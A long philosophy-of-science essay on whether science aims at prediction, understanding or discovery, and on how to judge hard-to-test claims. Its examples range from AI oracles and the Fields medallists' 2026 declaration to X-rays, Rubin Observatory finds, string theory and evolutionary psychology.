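The most direct opposition comes from van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable. A scientist who accepts a theory about molecules need not believe that molecules exist. Van Fraassen thinks that a good explanation depends on what the person asking wants to know, so he treats explaining as a way people use science to satisfy some of their desires, not as part of science's aim.

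Salmon replies with Perrin's evidence for molecules. By 1913 Perrin had collected 13 ways of finding the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and their results agreed closely. One was to measure Brownian motion, and another was to pass a current through a silver solution. It takes 96,487 coulombs of charge to deposit the standard amount of silver, and each silver atom needs one electron's charge, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so the standard amount contains 6.02 × 10²³ atoms. If there were no molecules or atoms, it would be a remarkable coincidence that such different experiments gave nearly the same number.

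Van Fraassen answered in 2009 that the agreement shows scientists can measure the theory's quantities in many consistent ways, which is a merit even if nobody believes in molecules. He is right that no experiment forces anyone to believe in them. But molecules would explain the agreement, and someone who declines to believe in them has to leave it unexplained. He and Salmon disagree about whether that is a loss.

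The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that science aims at understanding for limited human minds, and agrees with van Fraassen that it does not aim simply at truth. Scientists knowingly use false assumptions because these make it easier to see what matters. The ideal gas law, for instance, ignores collisions between molecules, which make little difference to many of the things it explains. Her view accounts well for what scientists do, but it implies that a more capable mind might want a different science, with fewer simplifications.

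### Whether science has a goal at all

Someone might dismiss the dispute as a matter of definition, since scientists want many things and people can use the word "science" for all of what they do or only for the part that aims at prediction. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom argues that science as a whole has no aim, and that claims about progress only express the preferences of the people who make them.

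In a second paper, *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén accepts that science probably has no aim. Individual scientists have aims, but these include winning prizes and earning more money, and nobody thinks that science progresses whenever a scientist gets a pay rise. Dellsén denies that progress depends on an aim. If you hide a friend's cigarettes and take them for walks, their health can improve even if they are determined to ruin it. For Dellsén, what matters is which kinds of research are worth doing and worth public money, and there is no more reason to call answers to this question mere preferences than there is for any other claim about what is good.

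This is a better question than the one in the original argument, and the oracle still helps answer it. People who had the oracle would still lack something worth wanting from science, because they could not design most of the things they needed.

### Understanding as compressed prediction

Some computer scientists hold that to understand something is to compress it, which would tie understanding closely to prediction. Suppose a weather observer records each hour of the day as wet or dry, using 24 symbols. If a cold front passes every day and always brings six hours of rain, the observer need record only the hour when the rain starts, which takes 5 yes-or-no symbols. Information theorists add up two lengths,

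L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the length of the rule and L(D|M) is the length of what is left to record once the reader has the rule. If writing out the rule takes 200 symbols, it pays for itself on the eleventh day, since it saves 19 a day.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that compression is a sign of understanding but not the same thing. Kepler compressed Tycho's observations into three laws by finding patterns in the planets' motion. A stenographer could also have shortened the observations by copying them out in shorthand, but shorthand uses patterns in the notation, so it would not have helped anyone predict where Venus would be next year. On their account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related, which lets a person predict and therefore compress.

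Queloz and Beckmann think we care about understanding because it shows us whom to trust and learn from. A doctor who can say what would change the diagnosis will probably cope with an unusual case. People also have to remember what they understand, demonstrate it to others and teach it, so they prefer a few simple principles. A neural network trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to be simple, and Queloz and Beckmann expect such systems to have "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to pass on. They place history at the opposite extreme, because historians' simple models of how wars begin or empires fall predict little but still capture some of what depends on what.

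One difficulty is that some explanations hardly shorten the description of what they explain. Newton's laws, with the starting positions and speeds, already describe very briefly how three bodies will move. Someone who then learns why three bodies can behave chaotically when two do not has understood something important, but can barely shorten that description. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that this person can now identify other chaotic systems without calculating their motion. That answer works, but it relies on what the person can predict about new cases, not on the length of any record.

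Their account also makes understanding valuable mainly for what it enables people to do. It may be right about why people first cared about understanding. But people often come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means, so why they first cared does not settle whether understanding is now an end in itself.

### The mathematicians' declaration

The mathematical counterpart of Deutsch's oracle is a machine that can determine whether any statement is true. Mathematicians had to think about something close to this in September 2026, when Terence Tao posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration appeared a week after AI solved one of the field's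 biggest open problems.

The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The signatories fear that mass-produced true-or-false verdicts, often announced in a rush, will leave no time for this work and "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

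Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, replies that mathematicians differ. Some solve problems in order to understand, others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and neither attitude is wrong. Gowers does agree that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven he tried to prove that no cube is the sum of two other cubes, and began by listing the differences between successive cubes:

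- The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61.
- Those differences differ by 12, 18 and 24.
- Those differ by 6 and 6.

Gowers never found the proof, but he later understood this part of mathematics much better for having discovered it himself. Leonhard Euler had proved the result about cubes some 200 years earlier. Euler's proof did not stop Gowers from learning, though he might have tried less hard if he had known about it.

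In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the aim, but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He writes that it would be strange to blame machines for being good at producing what the institutions asked for. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof classifying the finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

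Nguyen's example shows that mathematicians can accept a result that no single person grasps, but humans wrote that proof, and different people understood different parts of it. The medallists' claim about what mathematics is for does not depend on their forecast that fast solutions will do harm. They offer no evidence for the forecast beyond recent experience, and it could turn out wrong if mathematicians study the machines' proofs and learn new ideas from them.

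### An oracle that also designs

Deutsch's argument relies on his oracle only making predictions. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) describes a stronger oracle. On request, it supplies a vaccine that works or a proof that a computer can check, but it never explains why its answers are correct. People with this oracle would not need theories to build a spaceship.

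Heidari and Mohseni argue that science should still aim at lasting understanding, shared among people, even if AI is better at every research task. They give three reasons. Understanding is an achievement worth having in itself. It lets a community notice and correct mistakes, including those of the systems it relies on. And people cannot govern their world together if they cannot question the knowledge they act on.

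The strongest objection they consider is that if research by AI alone would cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human understanding could lead to more deaths. They reply that doctors can use a treatment that works while researchers find out why, as happened with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still happens with lithium. They concede that speed may have to come first in an emergency, and that money spent on explaining old results can't be spent on finding new ones.

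Another objection is that scientists already rely on experts whose work they do not understand. Heidari and Mohseni answer that somebody in the community understands that work and can answer questions about it, whereas perhaps nobody understands the machine's. They would therefore label a result "verified" once people have checked that it is correct, and "understood" only when people can also explain, defend and challenge it. Dellsén's revised account is less demanding, because a published proof can already be progress if it enables people to understand more. The two views may differ on a correct proof so long that people could follow it only in principle.

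To find out whether understanding is also valuable in itself, suppose the oracle never fails, nobody can take it away, and people still decide together what to ask for. These assumptions remove the need to catch mistakes and the concern about self-government. Many people would still want to know why the vaccine works, just as many now want to know how distant galaxies formed, although they will never use the answer. This is good evidence that people value understanding for its own sake, but it doesn't show that they value it above everything else, or how much public money it deserves.

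If the oracle also gave clear explanations to anyone who asked, people could understand the world by studying its answers, as students do with a textbook. They would have the understanding that Deutsch's oracle does not provide, without having discovered any of it themselves.

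## Discovery as an end in itself

Even an oracle that gives clear explanations can explain only what people think to ask about. Before November 1895 nobody would have asked an oracle how X-rays work, because nobody knew X-rays existed.

Discovering something is different from predicting or explaining it, and different people may do each. Mendeleev predicted gallium, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered it, and physicists explained its chemical behaviour only in the twentieth century, when they worked out how electrons are arranged in atoms.

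### Expected and unexpected discoveries

In 1962 Thomas Kuhn distinguished two kinds of discovery. In the first, scientists know what they are looking for before they find it. The neutrino is an example. Physicists in the 1920s noticed that electrons leaving certain radioactive nuclei usually carried less energy than the nuclei had lost. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carried off the rest, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it near a nuclear reactor in 1956. Kuhn put radio waves and the elements missing from Mendeleev's table in the same group. In the second kind, scientists observe something before they have a correct idea of what it is. Oxygen and X-rays were his main examples.

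One scientist can expect a discovery that another does not. Schindler, in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, gives the example of the positron. Carl Anderson found it in 1932 with little help from theory, while Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini found it at about the same time with the help of Dirac's equation.

In his chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn wrote that finding an expected element was an occasion "only for congratulations, not for surprise". Some physicists felt this way when experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012, almost 50 years after theorists had predicted it. Schindler (2015) collects their reactions in *Scientific Discovery*. Sean Carroll called the result a bittersweet victory, because physicists had learned nothing surprising. Stephen Hawking called it "a pity in a way", because the great advances in physics had come from results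 nobody expected. These physicists wanted more from an experiment than a successful prediction, but Hawking's reason suggests he valued surprises partly because they lead to better theories.

### The glowing screen

Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays, which physicists produced by passing electricity through a glass tube with most of the air pumped out. He covered the tube closely with black card, which blocked every kind of light then known, and darkened the room. *On a New Kind of Rays* reports that paper coated with barium platinocyanide, a chemical that glows under some kinds of radiation, lit up whenever he ran the tube. The paper still glowed two metres from the tube, although cathode rays travel only a few centimetres through air.

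Röntgen spent seven weeks investigating the cause. It travelled from the tube in straight lines and cast shadows. A magnet did not deflect it, though it would have deflected cathode rays. He concluded that he had found a new kind of ray, somewhat like light.

Physicists in 1895 knew of visible, infrared and ultraviolet radiation. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism allowed for waves of other lengths, but not everyone accepted it, and nobody had used it to predict that a cathode-ray tube would emit very short ones. Kuhn concluded that physicists could not have predicted X-rays from the theories they had, though those theories did not clearly rule them out.

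The discovery of X-rays shocked people, and Lord Kelvin at first called it a hoax. Many laboratories had cathode-ray tubes, so physicists must have been producing X-rays for years without knowing it. They now had to shield their equipment and repeat some earlier work. At least one other investigator had already seen a screen glow but had not recognized its significance.

### What a discoverer has to know

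Kuhn held that discovering something means recognising both that it exists and what it is. If recognising what something is required a full explanation, nobody could discover a thing before explaining it. But Kuhn never settled how much a discoverer has to get right. He denied that Joseph Priestley had discovered oxygen, because Priestley thought the gas was air without phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. He also hesitated to credit Antoine Lavoisier with the discovery, because Lavoisier wrongly believed oxygen gas contained a "matter of heat".

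Robert Hudson proposed that a discoverer needs only a description good enough to pick the thing out, so he credits Priestley with discovering oxygen. Schindler replies that this would make the first person to produce cathode rays the discoverer of the electron, since "whatever makes the glass glow green" picks out electrons. He requires the discoverer to identify some of the thing's essential properties, enough to distinguish it from everything else known at the time. J. J. Thomson did this in 1897 when he showed that cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles much lighter than atoms, though he did not know that electrons also behave like waves.

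Röntgen had learned enough to tell X-rays apart from every known ray, but he could not explain them. He wrongly suggested that they might be vibrations of the ether along their direction of travel. Most physicists accepted that X-rays were very short waves like those of light only after 1912, when Max von Laue and his colleagues passed them through a crystal and got the pattern such waves would make.

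Physicists knew about X-rays from 1895 but could not explain them until 1912. The discovery added to their knowledge before the explanation did. If knowledge of what the world contains is valuable for its own sake, then so is a discovery, whether or not an explanation follows. X-rays are a poor test of that premise because doctors were using them within weeks. A discovery with no practical use would be a better test.

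### Listing what is in the sky

Survey astronomers photograph large areas of sky and record whatever is there. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first images in June 2025 and a year later began a ten-year survey, photographing the southern sky every few days. In April 2026 the observatory announced that astronomers had found more than 11,000 new asteroids in six weeks of preliminary images. About 380 of them orbit beyond Neptune, where astronomers had found some 5,000 objects in the previous three decades.

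The images also contained asteroids that earlier astronomers had discovered and then lost. Those astronomers had not observed the asteroids for long enough to make useful predictions of where they would be later.

*Lightcurves, Rotation Periods, and Colors* (Greenstreet, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how fast the first of the new asteroids spin. One of them, 2025 MN45, is about 700 metres wide and turns once every 1.88 minutes, according to Quanta Magazine's *Rubin Tracks Skyscraper-Size Asteroids, Failed Supernovas, and Interstellar Visitors* (2026). The researchers had not expected an asteroid of that size to rotate in less than ten minutes.

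Astronomers think that most asteroids this big are piles of rubble with only gravity holding them together. Loose rocks at the equator of a spinning ball will stay on it only if each turn takes at least

√(3π/Gρ),

where G is the gravitational constant and ρ is the ball's density. For 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, this is about 8,400 seconds, or 2.3 hours. The asteroid takes 113 seconds. The force needed to hold a rock in place grows with the square of the spin rate, so here it is (8,400/113)², or about 5,500 times what gravity supplies. The asteroid must therefore be solid. It may be a piece of the core of a small planet that broke up, but nobody knows yet.

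Survey astronomers also discover things they expected to find. In October 2026 they announced 2026 ED138, an object beyond Pluto's orbit that may be a dwarf planet. LSST:UK's *First dwarf planet candidate discovered by Rubin* (2026) quotes the planetary scientist Megan Schwamb, who was not very surprised because analysis of earlier surveys had suggested that one or two such large, bright objects remained to be found.

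Cerny, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of the Distant, Ultra-Faint Milky Way Satellite Aquarius IV*, report a clump of stars about 355,000 light years away. They think it is a tiny galaxy orbiting ours, but it could be a star cluster. So they have discovered an object without being sure what kind of object it is.

Nobody will ever use Aquarius IV for anything practical. Cerny and colleagues do give a scientific reason to look for such galaxies, which consist mostly of dark matter and so help physicists test theories about it. But even if astronomers knew that Aquarius IV could never help test a theory, many of them, and many other people, would still rather know that it is there. This is a guess, but it fits the pleasure people take in maps of places they will never visit.

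### The gorilla in the data

Survey astronomers still have to decide what to search for. Cerny and colleagues searched for groups of stars about 13 billion years old and poor in heavy elements, because the known satellites of this type have such stars. A satellite with much younger stars would have been harder to find this way. The observatory's alert system is less selective because it flags anything that has changed since earlier images. SLAC (2026), which helps run the observatory, reports 800,000 alerts on the night of 24 February and eventually expects up to 7 million a night. No team can look at them all, so astronomers have to filter them by what they think is interesting.

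*A hypothesis is a liability* (Yanai and Lercher, 2020) describes an experiment testing whether looking for something specific makes people miss other things. Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students invented data on the body mass index and one day's step count of 1,786 people, with men and women in separate files. They asked one group to test three hypotheses, for example that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and to report anything else they could conclude. They asked the other group only what they concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a picture of a waving gorilla.

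Students without hypotheses were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8. Yanai and Lercher describe this as almost five times more likely, but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If 30 per cent of the students with hypotheses found the gorilla, for example, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 67 per cent of those without hypotheses did, a little over twice the proportion.

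The result is also based on only 33 of the 44 students. If the instructions made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100. Students with hypotheses seemed more likely to give up early or not start (odds ratio 2.15), though chance could easily explain that difference. If the comparison left out the students who gave up, the remaining groups may have differed in more than their instructions.

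Felin and colleagues (2021) objected that nobody can observe anything without hypotheses, and that hypotheses are the main source of scientific discovery. Yanai and Lercher had themselves pointed out that a student must already know what gorillas look like to see one in a cloud of points. Yanai and Lercher (2021) answered that somebody has to think of an idea before anyone can test it. They recommend exploring a rich set of data with an open mind, either in addition to testing a planned hypothesis or instead of it.

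The two sides partly use "hypothesis" in different senses. Röntgen expected the screen to stay dark because the tube was covered and the room was dark, and without that expectation he would have had no reason to find the glow strange. But he was not testing a hypothesis about new rays. The experiment is modest evidence that a list of specific questions can distract people from simple steps such as plotting the data, but it does not show that people discover more when they expect nothing.

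Expectations can also make things harder to notice. In 1949 Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people normal playing cards and wrongly coloured ones, such as a red spade. People typically needed 114 milliseconds to identify the wrongly coloured cards correctly, and 28 for the normal ones.

### Counting ladybirds

One objection to valuing discovery for its own sake is that most facts are not worth finding. In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré discussed Tolstoy's complaint that scientists who pursue science for its own sake choose their facts by whim. Tolstoy wanted them to choose facts for their usefulness, and asked whether they had nothing better to do than count the ladybirds on the planet. Poincaré agreed that scientists must choose, but preferred facts that are likely to recur and facts that reveal connections between seemingly unrelated things. If he was right, a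 discovery matters because of what it helps people explain.

Someone can value discovery for its own sake and still think a count of all ladybirds would be nearly worthless, just as someone can value conversation for its own sake without enjoying every conversation. But they still have to say what makes some discoveries matter more than others, and how much a discovery helps to explain is only part of the answer. If astronomers found life on another planet, most people would think it important, even if biologists learned nothing new from it about how life works. People care about some questions of what exists, such as whether we are alone, regardless of whether the answers contribute to any theory.

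The importance of X-rays is harder to classify. They mattered before anyone could explain them, but someone who denies that discovery is an end in itself could reply that they mattered because they so badly needed explaining. That is probably true for physicists, but less so for the public, who were fascinated by photographs of the bones in living hands.

Some dull facts become important later. The harlequin ladybird, an Asian species, reached Britain in 2004. In 2012 Helen Roy and colleagues used records of ladybird sightings to show that the native two-spot ladybird had declined by 44 per cent in the five years after the harlequin's arrival. They could measure the decline only because people had recorded ladybirds earlier. This is a good reason to keep some records without knowing their use, though nobody can record everything. But it makes the records valuable as a means rather than as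 ends in themselves.

Most of the 11,000 asteroids are further examples of a familiar kind of object. Few people will care about any particular one, but astronomers can use the pattern of their orbits to work out how the planets moved when the solar system was young. Most of the survey's scientific value therefore comes from explanation, though it also has practical value in spotting asteroids that might hit the Earth. The case for discovery as an end in itself is stronger for new kinds of thing, such as X-rays, than for more examples of a familiar kind.

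### Checking that a discovery is real

Another objection is that confirming a discovery requires making predictions. Cerny and colleagues searched about 3,000 square degrees of sky at 16 possible distances. If each square arcminute at each distance counts as a separate look, they took about 170 million looks. Random clumping of stars would produce a 3σ signal (σ is a common measure of how far a result stands out from chance) in about one look in 740, giving some 230,000 false satellites. Aquarius IV stood out at 8σ. Under the same assumptions, chance would produce a signal that strong in only about one in ten million such searches.

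The assumptions are too simple, since faint galaxies can look like stars. So the team also relied on the prediction that, if Aquarius IV is real, images from a different camera should show extra stars in the same place. An earlier search of such images had found a signal there, at about 6σ, but nobody had recognised it as a new satellite. Testing a further prediction may settle what the object is. If it is a galaxy rich in dark matter, its stars should move faster than the gravity of the visible stars alone would allow.

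So nobody can give up prediction and rely on discovery instead, but that does not make discovery only a kind of prediction. The astronomers compared the two cameras to find out whether the satellite exists, and matching images were a means to that end. Geologists had the same kind of aim when they checked other sites for the iridium layer, which they had found by accident.

The same kind of check separated Röntgen's rays from Blondlot's. Other physicists repeated Röntgen's experiments within weeks, using tubes they already owned. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory, where Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread N-rays into a spectrum. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark. If the spectrum had been real, it should have disappeared, but Blondlot went on reporting it.

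## How to judge claims that are hard to test

Robert Wood needed only a moment to test Blondlot's N-rays. Many claims are much harder to check, and critics often dismiss them as untestable. People use that word for at least five different situations, only two of which are serious faults in a claim.

Some claims can't be tested by any possible observation. In 1921 Bertrand Russell imagined that the world had begun five minutes ago, complete with fossils and people who "remember" a past that never happened. We would observe the same things whether or not this were true, so every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can neither disprove the claim nor give anyone a reason to believe it.

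Other claims can be tested, but only in the future. In 1705 Halley argued that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single comet, and that it would return in 1758. He died in 1742, and an amateur astronomer saw the comet on Christmas Day 1758. Nobody could test the claim for half a century, but it was clear from the start that the comet's failure to return would count against it.

An event in the distant past may have left only traces, but scientists have tested many claims about such events, including the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

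Sometimes people can test only parts of a claim. Since the 1980s some climate scientists have warned that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. Testing the whole claim would take a nuclear war, but forest fires in British Columbia tested part of it in 2017. Their smoke rose from about 12 kilometres to 23 kilometres within two months because sunlight heated the soot in it. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported that some of it stayed up for more than eight months. The warnings depend on smoke rising in this way, so the fires tested one step of the argument, though not how much soot burning cities would produce.

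Finally, defenders may bend a claim to fit any result, as Popper accused Adler's followers of doing, and then fitting the facts doesn't support it. This and Russell's case are the serious faults. The other reasons for calling a claim untestable make it hard to check but don't count against it.

### What a known fact can do for a claim

We can still judge a claim that yields no forecast by comparing how probable it and its rivals make the facts we already know. Suppose we give a claim a probability of 1 per cent and its only rival 99 per cent, and that some known fact had a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.05 if the rival is true. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds on the claim rise from 1:99 to 10:99, and its probability rises to about 9 per cent. The claim is still probably false, but it is now worth investigating.

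Now suppose that the claim is loose and has 20 equally plausible variants, only one of which fits the fact. That variant gives the fact a probability of 0.5 and the other 19 give it practically none, so the probability of the fact under the claim as a whole is

0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025.

This is half of the rival's 0.05, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the probability of the claim falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

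As the claim's defenders will point out, the variant that fits has become more probable, rising from 0.05 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But the other 19 variants now have a probability of zero, so the claim as a whole is also only about 0.5 per cent probable. Someone who looks only at the variant that fits will think the claim's probability has risen to 9 per cent, which is about 18 times too high.

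The claim can recover if its defenders stop adjusting it. Suppose they keep the surviving variant unchanged, and it makes a second, independent fact ten times more probable than the rival does. The claim's probability rises to about 5 per cent, and a third such fact raises it to about 34 per cent. If they instead have to choose again among 20 variants for each new fact, the claim's odds halve each time.

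### Explanations that are hard to vary

People can seldom count a claim's variants, but they can often tell how easily the claim could be changed and still fit the evidence. Deutsch makes this his main test of an explanation in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain.

His example is the Greek myth that winter comes because Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, grieves each year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another god and the grief with a quarrel, and the story would explain winter equally well. The myth was testable, since it gave no reason for Australia to be warm while Greece was cold. But a storyteller who heard about Australia could have added that Demeter drives the warmth away from wherever she is.

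The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis tilts by 23.4 degrees. At 50 degrees north, the noon Sun is therefore 63.4 degrees above the horizon at midsummer and 16.6 at midwinter, so level ground receives about three times as much sunlight at noon in summer (sin 63.4° ÷ sin 16.6° ≈ 3.1). The same tilt makes the seasons opposite in the southern hemisphere and means that the midnight Sun can be seen only above about 66.6 degrees of latitude. Changing the tilt to fit observations at one place would make the predictions for other places wrong.

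Deutsch also uses the example of a claim that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. A researcher could test it next week, so it meets Popper's criterion, but Deutsch thinks nobody should bother, because it comes with no account of how grass would work. There are endless similar claims about other plants and amounts, and nobody could test them all. Even a positive result would leave the cure very unlikely. Suppose the grass cure starts with a probability of one in 10,000, and a trial detects a real cure 80 per cent of the time and wrongly reports one 5 per cent of the time. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the probability only to about one in 600.

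An explanation can be hard to vary and still be wrong. In 1596 Kepler explained why there were six planets by fitting one of the five regular solids, such as the cube, into each of the five gaps between their spheres. Exactly five such solids are possible, so his explanation did not allow a seventh planet. William Herschel discovered one, Uranus, in 1781. Deutsch's test of whether an explanation is hard to vary is a good guide to which claims deserve attention, but it cannot replace comparing them with the facts.

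### Parts and track records

Confirming part of a claim can raise the probability of the whole only to a limited extent. Suppose a conclusion requires three independent steps, each with a probability of 0.5. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125. If tests raise one step to 0.9, the conclusion rises to 0.225, and if they raise a second step to 0.9, it rises to 0.405. Even if researchers confirmed both steps with certainty, the conclusion would be no more probable than the untested step, at 0.5. But if any one step fails, so does the argument.

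People can also test the method behind a claim on questions with known answers. In 1949 James Arnold and Willard Libby reported tests of radiocarbon dating, which uses the slow decay of a form of carbon in dead plants and animals. They dated objects of known age, including wood from Egyptian tombs more than 4,500 years old, and the results agreed well with the known ages. This gave archaeologists good reason to trust the method on objects that nobody could date in any other way.

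Such a record is reliable only for cases like those in it. Later comparisons with tree rings showed that radiocarbon dates for the oldest of these periods were several centuries too young, because the amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied. This problem is worse for claims about something unprecedented, because no earlier case closely resembles it.

### String theory and the multiverse

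String theorists hope to describe gravity and the other forces with one theory, in which every particle is a tiny vibrating string. In most versions, physicists could see the strings directly only in collisions about a million billion times more energetic than those at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. The theory also has, by a common estimate, 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, each describing a universe with different particles and forces. Some cosmologists think that new regions of space are always forming, and infer that there is a multiverse in which many of these solutions describe real regions.

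In 2014 the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk protested in *Nature* that some physicists wanted to exempt such theories from experimental tests because the theories were elegant and explained so much. They asked what evidence would persuade the theorists to give up a theory, and held that if no evidence would, the theory is not scientific. They also complained that the multiverse could account for whatever astronomers measured, since every combination of values would exist somewhere, which is the problem of the 20 variants on a much larger scale.

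One of the people they criticised was the philosopher Richard Dawid, who had argued in 2013 that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before they can test it. They may have searched hard for alternatives and found none. The theory may have solved problems it wasn't designed to solve. And earlier theories developed in a similar way, such as the one that predicted the Higgs boson, may have turned out to be right.

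These are real reasons, but they are weaker than they look. Suppose physicists would fail to find a good rival 80 per cent of the time if string theory is true and 40 per cent of the time if it is false. Their failure would then only double the odds that string theory is true. For most of the nineteenth century astronomers had no serious rival to Newton's law of gravitation, yet it was false. The record of particle physics is also mixed. Many of the physicists who expected the Higgs boson also expected the Large Hadron Collider to reveal supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner. Experimenters there have found no such partners.

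Ellis and Silk objected that theorists respond to each of these failures by adjusting supersymmetry. On her blog Backreaction, Hossenfelder criticizes the theory for adding assumptions that nobody needed to explain any data, but she does not object to the adjusting. Supporters of supersymmetry would answer that they wanted to explain why the Higgs boson is so light. They and Hossenfelder disagree about whether a surprising number needs an explanation.

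String theorists can also appeal to known facts. They argue that general relativity follows from their theory, so the theory deserves as much credit as Einstein's for explaining the bending of light and the motion of Mercury. Hossenfelder accepts the principle, but she says that string theory yields general relativity in ten dimensions, with extra particles and fields that conflict with observation. String theorists need several more assumptions to remove the conflict, she says, which leaves them with a more complicated theory that fits the data no better. Her comparison leaves out the main attraction of string theory, that it might reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, which Einstein's theory doesn't do. That is a good reason to work on string theory, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true.

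The physicist Sean Carroll argued in 2018 that physicists should judge the multiverse like any other idea, by how well it accounts for what they can see. Regions that nobody can observe may still be part of the best account. The strongest example for his side is the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, which rough calculations put about 10¹²⁰ times too high. In 1987 Steven Weinberg reasoned that if its value varies between regions, people can live only where it is small enough for galaxies to form. The value we observe should therefore be less than several hundred times the density of matter, but it had no reason to be exactly zero, although most physicists then expected it to be. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which implies a value a little over twice the density of matter.

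Hugo Martel, Paul Shapiro and Weinberg calculated that between 5 and 12 per cent of observers in such a multiverse would measure a value that small. A probability of 5 per cent is low, but the rival expectation, a value of exactly zero, fits the measurement far worse, so Ellis and Silk cannot say that no observation bears on the idea. The success is still modest, because it concerns a single number and the prediction becomes much looser if other features of the universe, such as how clumpy its matter was at the start, also vary between regions.

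Some string theorists have tried to make their theory easier to refute. In 2018 Cumrun Vafa and colleagues conjectured that string theory does not allow the energy of empty space to stay constant at a positive value. In 2025 researchers on DESI, a survey of galaxies, reported signs that this energy is weakening, though the evidence fell short of what physicists require for a discovery. But other string theorists think the theory does allow a constant positive value. Until they agree on what the theory implies, neither a constant nor a weakening value can be strong evidence for or against the theory.

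### Stories about the evolved mind

Evolutionary psychologists explain habits of mind as adaptations, features that spread because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In 1979 Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained that when one adaptive story fails, biologists tend to invent another and rarely ask whether the feature is an adaptation at all.

Douglas and Magnus distinguish a framework, the broad background that researchers work from, from the particular theories they test. For example, people who grow up in harsh conditions are often small, and researchers with an adaptationist framework look for a benefit in this, while those with a medical framework see it as damage. Nobody can test either framework directly. But an adaptationist can propose that smaller people do better when food is scarce because they need less of it, and then measure body size, food intake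 and physical performance. The framework gains or loses support depending on whether the theory succeeds.

Leda Cosmides tested one such theory in 1989, that people have an evolved ability to spot cheats. She used a puzzle in which each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. To check the rule you must turn over the E and the 7, but most people turn over the E and the 4, or the E alone. Cosmides gave people a puzzle with the same logic about an invented tribe, in which a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. About three-quarters chose the right cards when the story presented cassava as a privilege that men had to earn, but only about a fifth did when it presented the rule as a fact about who lives where.

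The result counts against the idea that people just do better with familiar rules, since nobody had met this rule before. But in 1995 Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto got more than half of their volunteers to choose correctly with rules that involved no cheating, by making exceptions to the rule seem worth looking for. People could also have learned to watch for cheats over a lifetime of dealing with others. Cosmides's theory made a risky prediction that came true, but that success is much better evidence about how adults reason than about why they came to reason that way.

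Researchers changed an adaptive story about pregnancy sickness and then tested it again. Margie Profet proposed that the nausea protects the embryo from toxins in plants. In 2000 Samuel Flaxman and Paul Sherman reviewed the evidence and found that women's strongest aversions were to meat, fish, poultry and eggs. They concluded that the main danger was microbes in animal food. At that point they had only fitted the story to a fact they already had. But they also compared 27 traditional societies and found that the seven without reports of pregnancy sickness were less likely to depend on animal foods.

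The finding that women who feel sick miscarry less often has also been cited as evidence that pregnancy sickness is protective. This is weaker evidence, because a healthy placenta makes more of the hormones that cause nausea. Women whose pregnancies are going well would then feel sicker whether or not the nausea protects anyone, so the finding is about equally likely under either explanation.

Evolutionary psychologists' theories can also fail. Several had argued that women prefer more masculine faces at fertile times of the month, but in 2018 Benedict Jones and colleagues found no good evidence of this in a study of 584 women. Results like this show that the field is not just a set of untestable stories, though making sense of a habit is still not enough reason to accept a story, because many others would make sense of it too. Even if a framework can explain any single trait, its explanations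 have to be consistent with each other. A psychologist cannot explain one trait by supposing that ancestral fathers helped to raise their children, and another by supposing that they did not.

### Warnings of AI catastrophe

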